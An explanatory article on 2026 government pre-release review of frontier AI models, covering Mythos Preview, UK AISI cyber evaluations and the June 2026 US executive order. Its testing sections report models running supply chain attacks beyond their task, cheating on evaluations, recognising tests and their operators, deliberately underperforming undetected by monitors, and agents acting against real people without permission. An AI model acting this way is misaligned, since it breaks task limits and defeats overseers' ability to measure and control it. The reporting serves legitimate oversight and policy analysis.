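# Government review and announcement of frontier AI models before release

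## What official review of AI models before release means

Official review of an AI model before release means that a government, or a body working for one, examines the model before its developer makes it widely available. The review concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that match or exceed the most capable of their time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines them by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. In 2026 the United States government went beyond testing such models when it asked one developer to hold back a launch and forced another to withdraw models from public use. People in and around the industry began to argue about what a government may properly do in such cases.

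### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model's development starts with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Further training shapes how it answers and what it refuses. The developer then measures what the model can do and has red teams attack it to find weaknesses and openings for misuse. After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom and in what form. Some regulators want developers to justify that decision in writing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to European rules that require companies to give their reasons for going ahead, and to a growing interest in safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

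Developers often use a staged release, in which a few vetted organisations (trusted partners) get the model first, access widens in steps, and the general public gets it weeks later or not at all. An official review can take place before the trusted partners get the model, or after they do but before anyone else does. Either way, the developer's own staff have already started using it, and some people think that is too late. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the maker of Claude), proposed in November 2026 that developers also assess risks before each training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

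The form of release matters as much as the timing. The developer of a hosted model keeps the parameters (the numbers produced by training) on computers it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. This lets the developer watch for misuse, tighten a safeguard quickly or shut the service down. If the developer instead publishes the parameters, making the model open-weight, anyone can run it and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove its safeguards. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentions this danger alongside the benefits of open weights for innovation (Federal Register, 2023).

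A review of an open-weight model can make a difference only before the weights are published. A hosted model can be withdrawn after release, although withdrawal cannot undo what users have already done with it. An attacker who has used the model to find a software flaw, for example, still knows about the flaw. The case for compulsory review before release therefore looks stronger for open-weight models. Yet the models at the centre of the American disputes of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, were all hosted, presumably because the most capable models were hosted.

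### Claude Mythos Preview and the turn in Washington

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that decision by reporting that, in a few weeks, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

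Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start by letting them use the model to search their own systems for flaws. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic would not release the model generally until safeguards could block its most dangerous outputs. The company later wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May, and that verifying and patching them was now the slow part of the work.

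These figures come from the company that sells the model, and outside evidence is more mixed. Luke James, in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, cites research by the firm AISLE Security, which found that open-source models could detect many of the same flaws Anthropic had showcased. He also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, rated Mythos the most capable on cybersecurity tasks but not dramatically better on every test. AISLE's finding covers only detection, and Anthropic said Mythos had also written working exploits. Still, if other models can find the same flaws, withholding Mythos gains less time than the announcement implied.

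At the time of the launch, the US government had no procedure for reviewing AI models before release. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models, initially those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, to report the results of their own red-team tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

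Fifteen months later, the Trump administration was considering a more intrusive approach. On 4 May 2026, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a draft framework under which the Pentagon would test the security of models before federal, state and local governments used them. The same day, the *New York Times* reported on a broader idea, an executive order that would set up a working group of technology executives and officials to design a review of new models before they reach the market. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) noted that the plan followed Britain's approach. A White House official called talk of an order speculation, but Trump signed one on 2 June.

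It is not certain how far Mythos caused this turn. The trade publication CIO Dive wrote that the model's debut upended the White House's calculations. But one of Axios' sources said that work on the Pentagon framework began before Mythos came out, and James notes that the *Times* quoted nobody who confirmed the link. Mythos may have sped up and widened work that parts of the government had already begun.

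### Five roles for a government

"Vetting" covered several different powers in those reports. Some officials, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. So it is possible to want one role for the state and reject another, and at least five are worth keeping apart:

1. Testing a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.
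2. Choosing its first users. In July 2026 a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies get the newest models, a choice that the developers had made until then.
3. Approving or blocking its release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.
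4. Withdrawing it afterwards. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls, rules that require a licence before a technology may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
5. Announcing it or vouching for it. The nearest example concerns a set of findings and not a model: in December 2026 the White House repeated its public assurance that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* relates.

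The Pentagon framework of May fits these only loosely, if at all. A government that tests software before using it is acting like any careful customer, and public access does not depend on the result.

The roles are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for companies' releases, and formally OpenAI was agreeing to a request when it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* rejects that description. Its author, Adam Conner, argues that OpenAI knew what the government could do to a company because the request came two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. Critics like him call the result de facto licensing, meaning a process that is voluntary in name but that developers cannot decline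 in practice.

It is hard to establish from outside whether he is right about OpenAI's reasons. But he does show that the difference between a test and an approval is what happens to a developer that refuses. Officials are testing if the developer faces no consequences, but they are licensing if it can expect to lose its product, regardless of the order's wording.

### Seven tests of legitimacy

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning that people subject to a power believe its holders exercise it rightfully. Good results do not guarantee that belief, and a government could stop the right model and still have no standing to do so. Abiri writes mainly about the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, but the administrative law commitments he lists (legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation, review) apply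 at least as well to officials who decide whether a model can be released.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns similar ideas into a scale. An arrangement is strong if a legislature has authorised it after deliberation and the reasons for decisions are public. It is strained if the criteria are proprietary or the democratic basis is in dispute. It fails if private actors hold something like governmental authority with no accountability to the people affected. That last grade is a problem for the view that release should simply be left to developers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations would get a head start in securing their software, and an organisation it passed over could complain only to Anthropic. The company seems to have recognised the problem, since its announcement suggested that an independent body might be best placed to do such work in the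 medium term.

One can draw seven tests from these sources and the critics of American policy: legal authority, published criteria, stated reasons, equal treatment of developers, technical competence, a time limit and a way to appeal. They can show whether the public has good grounds to accept an official decision, but not whether it does. Their importance varies with the government's role. Testing by agreement needs little legal authority, because the developer can end the arrangement, but it is pointless without technical competence. An official who vouches for a model asks the public to rely on his word, so competence and stated reasons matter most in that role. Blocking or withdrawing a model requires all seven.

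A review has legal authority if a statute gives the agency the power it uses. Otherwise, the developer is free to decline. As of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, no American law allowed the government to require reviews before release. Several bills would change that, but Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* still described them as proposals in November.

Published criteria tell a developer in advance which models a rule covers and what would make one fail. A detailed public test for dangerous cyber capabilities might also instruct attackers, so the June order calls for a classified benchmark. But the administration never published the framework it completed in August under that order, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and who has access to the text. Answering either question seems unlikely to help attackers, so the argument for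 a classified benchmark does not justify withholding this information.

Outsiders can hardly check whether a government treats everyone equally in its reviews unless it states its reasons. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) sets out the American standard for a licensing agency, whose criteria may not be arbitrary or capricious. The agency must support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently and have a reasonable basis for failing a model. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines that without such safeguards a president might secretly name his own party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold up one company's model while letting a rival in which his family has invested go ahead.

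Unlike those hypothetical cases, the dispute between the administration and Anthropic is real. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Conner allows that the later export controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. But unless the government makes its reasons public, outsiders cannot tell whether it imposed the controls for security or because of a grudge.

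Technical competence means having enough staff, computing power and access to distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely impressive. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, found that the June order left unclear what resources the technical work would have and which organisations should do what. Competence also goes out of date. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that models and safety techniques will advance faster than an agency can write rules, so criteria that made sense at one launch may be obsolete a few launches later.

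A time limit protects the developer from an endless review, which would amount to a ban that no official has to defend. But the Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to identify the risks. The June order gives the government a 30-day window. A fair limit depends on how long competent testing takes, which will differ between, say, a search for software exploits and a study of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

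Finally, an appeal lets someone other than the officials who made the decision review it. Abiri asks for accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. Conner wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever a president restricts a model, and possibly a power for Congress to override the president. Appeals also need to be fast, because if a developer wins only after a year, its competitors have probably overtaken the model by then.

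## Testing by government institutes in the United States and Britain

Government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing frontier models long before the American government first held one back. The developers consented to the tests. This arrangement lets the institutes avoid most questions about legal authority, but it leaves developers with considerable control over what the testers see and what happens afterwards.

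### Access by agreement

Between October 2023 and February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, started testing models before their release, according to its own record of its work. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced agreements between the US AI Safety Institute and two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department had set up the US institute after President Biden's 2023 order. The memoranda provided for early access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks (NIST, 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Such memoranda are not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

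Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the American institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety and to work on its recommendations with British colleagues. The two institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

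After the change of president, the American office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026, a day after the first reports of a possible executive order, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then the office had reported more than 40 assessments.

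UK AISI has similar access and apparently no statute behind it. A note under de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which suggests that it is not a regulator. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and it announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The request suggests that he had no power to compel them.

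The institutes differ more in their resources than in their powers. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story published in El Comercio. It has lost staff, and it dismissed a new director within days of hiring him in April 2026. His replacement left after a few months, and the office has stopped publishing its findings. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

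Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will let politicians soften or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be true, but more money would not help much if outsiders stopped trusting its results.

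### A test from start to finish

A test starts when the developer gives the institute access to a new model. The institute may receive a checkpoint, which is a version saved during training, and the developer may keep changing the model before launch. In 2025, for example, AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developer did not intend.

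The developer may also weaken or remove the model's safeguards for the test. The American agreements of May 2026 allow this, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. OpenAI has described a British test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the institute turned off the model's safety classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The aim was to measure underlying capability. If a model refuses to write an attack, the testers learn that its safeguards worked that time, but not whether it could have written the attack.

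UK AISI tests the safeguards separately. Its red teams look for a universal jailbreak, a general way of prompting a model that gets past its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

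The capability tests cover several fields, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the institute's set of 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks, which have four grades of difficulty. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden data. The institute then tests stronger models on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack takes many steps. Each attempt is limited to a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers read the transcripts afterwards to see how the model got its result.

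The time available for testing depends on when the developer opens access and when it wants to launch. Testing can be slow. On the institute's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, so ten runs of that length in a row would take nearly 18 days. An institute with enough computing power can do the runs at the same time, but people still have to study the results.

The developer can use the results to fix the model. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has described the work as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before wide use. Ministers may also learn the results early. The institute shared its December 2026 findings with Burnham before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The public relies on what the institute publishes and on the system card, a document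 about a model's abilities and risks that the developer usually publishes at launch.

If an institute is concerned by its test results, it can press the developer for changes and warn ministers. UK AISI can also publish the results. But these agreements give neither institute the power to stop a launch, and a developer may look at the same results and decide that its safeguards are good enough.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

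UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving the model network access and telling it to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control environment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the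 failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, chance may explain part of the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones". GPT-5.5's score on that range is two completions in Digital Watch's summary of an earlier report but three in the institute's May post. The success on "Cooling Tower" is less likely to be due to chance, because the earlier checkpoint had never completed it.

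Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute tested what the model does when nobody has asked it to attack a particular target. The test ran in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. Some runs ended in a software supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

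The institute published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model on 3 September. OpenAI had published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the card described independent tests of this kind, so a careful reader could have learned of the problem that day. The later publication date therefore does not mean that the finding came too late for OpenAI to consider, or that the company hid it. Socket does criticise the launch announcement for leaving the tests out.

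OpenAI went ahead with the launch. In its favour, the institute acknowledged that the company's standard safeguards aim to block such attacks. The institute added that developers may also need monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and that both could become less reliable as models improve. It was up to OpenAI to judge whether the protections were sufficient, whereas a licensing agency would have had to make that judgement itself and give its reasons.

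### What the results can establish

A model that completes an attack in a test can do so at least under those conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence of inability, because the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools. Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The institute caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. Its 2026 research on computing budgets found that raising the caps changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Testers with little time or money will therefore tend to underestimate a model's capabilities.

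The simulated networks have the opposite fault, because they are easier to attack than many real ones. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. The research organisation Epoch AI reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe may be due as much to safeguards and attackers as to the model, but it is still a reason not to treat benchmark results as forecasts of real-world harm.

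The institute responded by building a harder test. It spent five months on "Zero Energy", a simulated company with up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

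Even this network had no human security team and lacked some standard Windows protections. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Yet the institute described the results as a minimum and thought the models' real capabilities were probably higher. Both cautions are reasonable, but one makes the result look less alarming and the other more, so the score alone would give little help to an official deciding whether to allow a release.

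The version the institute tested may also differ from the one the public received. After the "Zero Energy" results came out, OpenAI replied that the institute had used a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards. That is a good reason not to treat the results as a description of the public model. But a jailbreak can bring a user closer to the model without safeguards, and the institute has found a way to bypass the safeguards in every system it has tested. Officials therefore need to know both how dangerous the model is without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to remove.

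A more serious problem with a single test before launch is that the model can change after it is tested. AISI learned from Mythos that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimates of what the most advanced systems can do. The agreements help by providing for access after release, so an institute can test again. A certificate for one checkpoint would be weak evidence about the next unless someone checked what had changed.

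More time would not fix every weakness in the tests. A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested, and the institute named this as the main limitation of its Astra results. In a 2026 experiment, the institute put an AI agent in a sandbox on its own research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The institute has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that, under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this.

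The institute has responded with tools for studying transcripts and a 2025 exercise that compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. It still regards finding kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and open problem. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a note to the model's system card warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

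Testing can also do harm. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the classifiers. OpenAI counted 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. AISI defended the work, saying it exists to uncover such behaviour in controlled conditions before more capable models spread. This is a reasonable defence, but a competent testing body must be able to contain what it tests, and in this case the conditions were not controlled enough. By October the institute was describing security changes it had made and others it planned.

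Better containment may tie the institutes more closely to the companies they examine. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and would recommend security controls to outside testers. This seems sensible after such incidents, but it also means that the developer chooses some of its testers and advises them on how to run the tests.

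Voluntary access has given the institutes models with their safeguards turned off and a chance to do research with the people who built them. A company compelled to hand over a model might offer only the legal minimum. But the voluntary arrangement is weakest when a finding threatens an expensive launch, which is also when testing matters most. The developer can then give the institute less time, ignore its advice or decline to renew the agreement, and the institute can do little except publish.

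The institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation because they can download the published parameters. In 2026 AISI tested the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The findings are useful to network defenders but come too late to influence the release.

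## The executive order of June 2026

The agreements in the previous section are between each developer and one civilian office, CAISI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give intelligence and security agencies early access to their models as well. It covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and developers may decline.

### From draft to signature

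Officials had considered much stricter rules. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. An early, unsigned draft would have made review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By mid-May the draft made review voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the draft, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

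Trump was to sign that draft on Thursday 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Some people told Nextgov/FCW instead that the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not come (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

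The better-documented explanation is lobbying. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI and crypto czar, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow them down and benefit China, and that a voluntary scheme would eventually become mandatory. Both the industry and Trump's supporters were divided. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a report that OpenAI supported the order. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged Trump to require testing.

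Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version in private. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the unsigned draft in full, and the two texts are nearly identical. The main change was to cut the government's maximum access period from 90 days to 30. Companies had reportedly pressed for 14. Sacks called this a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. The draft already contained, word for word, the promise not to create a licensing system, so Sacks's intervention shortened the review but was not what made it voluntary.

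### Patching before attackers arrive

Much of the order concerns the government's own defences. Section 2 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the military and the bodies that run national security systems 30 days to prioritise protecting their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had the same time to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA issued one on 10 June.

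CISA must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". This is the order's most direct help for defenders, but many of these organisations may be unable to use it. Vivek Chilukuri says in *Noteworthy* (2026), a clause-by-clause commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the good practice of a decade ago. His colleague Michelle Nie adds that CISA has lost about a third of its staff since 2025.

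The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities by 2 July, with companies that chose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scans for flaws so that they do not conflict, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Anthropic's partners had found that models discovered flaws faster than people could verify and fix them, and the clearinghouse addresses that bottleneck.

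The Treasury is an odd choice to run the clearinghouse, because CISA and NIST usually do such work. CSIS attributes the choice to worry about banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's role since April, when he and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

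### Why the NSA draws the line

Section 3 sets up the review. By 1 August, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order contains no score or example to indicate where that threshold might be.

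The three agencies had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology assistant, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST). But the order gives the final determination to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and other Pentagon representatives. NIST, the civilian standards agency, therefore has a say in how the tests work, but the NSA director does not have to consult it on the final determination.

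The wording leaves some doubt about what he determines. Read strictly, the sentence has him determine only the threshold, while a later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators assume he decides both. Who decides whether a model meets the threshold would matter a good deal if applying it took judgement, but little if it were a simple score.

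There is a reasonable case for putting the NSA in charge. It knows about attack methods that no public benchmark can include, so a test built on that knowledge should reveal more about the danger to real networks. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, recognises in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

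The order never mentions CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five leading developers. Daniel Remler of CNAS calls it a mystery that the office is not at least a joint leader. He also warns that giving the decision to an intelligence agency may send the wrong message to allies considering American technology. The omission followed a struggle inside the administration, which The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes as a three-way contest among the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides for control of AI policy. CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements shortly after posting it, while the White House was still working out the order, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Asked about CAISI, a White House spokeswoman did not explain the omission and said that numerous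 agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had warned American businesses, through its published findings, about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The order allows but does not require this division of labour, which seems sensible because the NSA could keep its exploits secret while CAISI published enough for outsiders to check the general approach.

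Unless the government publishes some information about the threshold, outsiders cannot tell how it changes. James Sanders of CNAS explains that evaluators often keep their test questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results. He also says that any threshold involves a choice between keeping it fixed, which will cover a growing share of models as more developers reach it, and raising it, which will cover only the leading ones. Classification gives the government more freedom to choose which models to cover, so the public has to trust the government more. Hickok notes that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

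A developer may know almost as little, since the agencies are required to share their assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right that the order provides no way to contest a designation. But the NSA could hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a company that declined the program might avoid the label until release. The label also imposes no duty by itself, and would do harm only if customers or other parts of the government treated the company differently because of it.

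Another weakness is that the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Sanders mentions biological risks as one omission. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Its developer could still take it to CAISI, whose agreements concern national security risks more generally, but the order does nothing to encourage that.

### Thirty days before the trusted partners

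Under section 3(b), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service follows this wording, but many accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release, including the Associated Press story *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). In a staged release, trusted partners can get a model months before the public does.

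The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The government gets the model first, for up to 30 days. Companies and other organisations get it next, for as long as the developer likes, because the order doesn't limit their access. The public gets it last, if at all. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 30, the public would wait 60 days after officials first got it.

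Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners on 7 April and had no plan to release it to the public, so a window counted back from public release would never have opened. A window counted back from 7 April could have opened on 8 March, giving officials a month to test the model, protect their own systems and discuss who should get it next.

But that month would also have delayed defenders outside government. Unless officials shared what they found, a company that could have used the model in April to find its own flaws would have had to wait or rely on weaker tools. The clearinghouse could partly make up for this delay by sending out patches during the window, although the order does not require the agencies to use it that way.

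Sacks's claim that 30 days would not delay releases depends on when the 30 days begin. A developer that hands over a nearly finished model while its own staff are still testing it may lose no time, but the government would be testing a version that could still change. If the developer waits until the model is final, it loses up to a month. The order leaves that choice open and sets no minimum period. It also doesn't require the agencies to reach a verdict, so a developer could go ahead on day 31 even if the tests were unfinished.

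The shorter window may also be easier for the government to staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources for the 90-day version, and cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had observed that companies recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every model were covered and every review ran its full length, the government would be conducting about six reviews at a time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

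Some cases do not fit the order's wording. A developer that skips trusted partners and launches straight to the public has no partner release to count back from, though the agencies would presumably count from the launch. Foreign testers are a harder case. When the draft still had 90 days, a technology industry source asked Axios whether sharing a model with Washington would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries for their own safety tests. The order does not define "other trusted partners", but if the term includes the UK AI Security Institute, the institute would get access only after the US government, which would fit poorly with the joint testing that the two countries did in 2024.

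The window also does not apply to models that a company uses only internally. Sanders points out that this might encourage developers to keep more of their models' use in-house.

### Choosing who gets a model early

The framework also lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners, a choice Anthropic made alone in April. Probably the best argument for involving officials is that they may know better than a software company which pipelines or hospitals attackers are targeting. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for the choice. The order also does not establish who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

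Because early access is valuable, the power to grant it is too. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" and could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic. Chilukuri fears that allies will have to keep pleading with Washington and Silicon Valley for tools to secure themselves. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, three of America's closest intelligence partners, got access to Mythos only in the week of the order.

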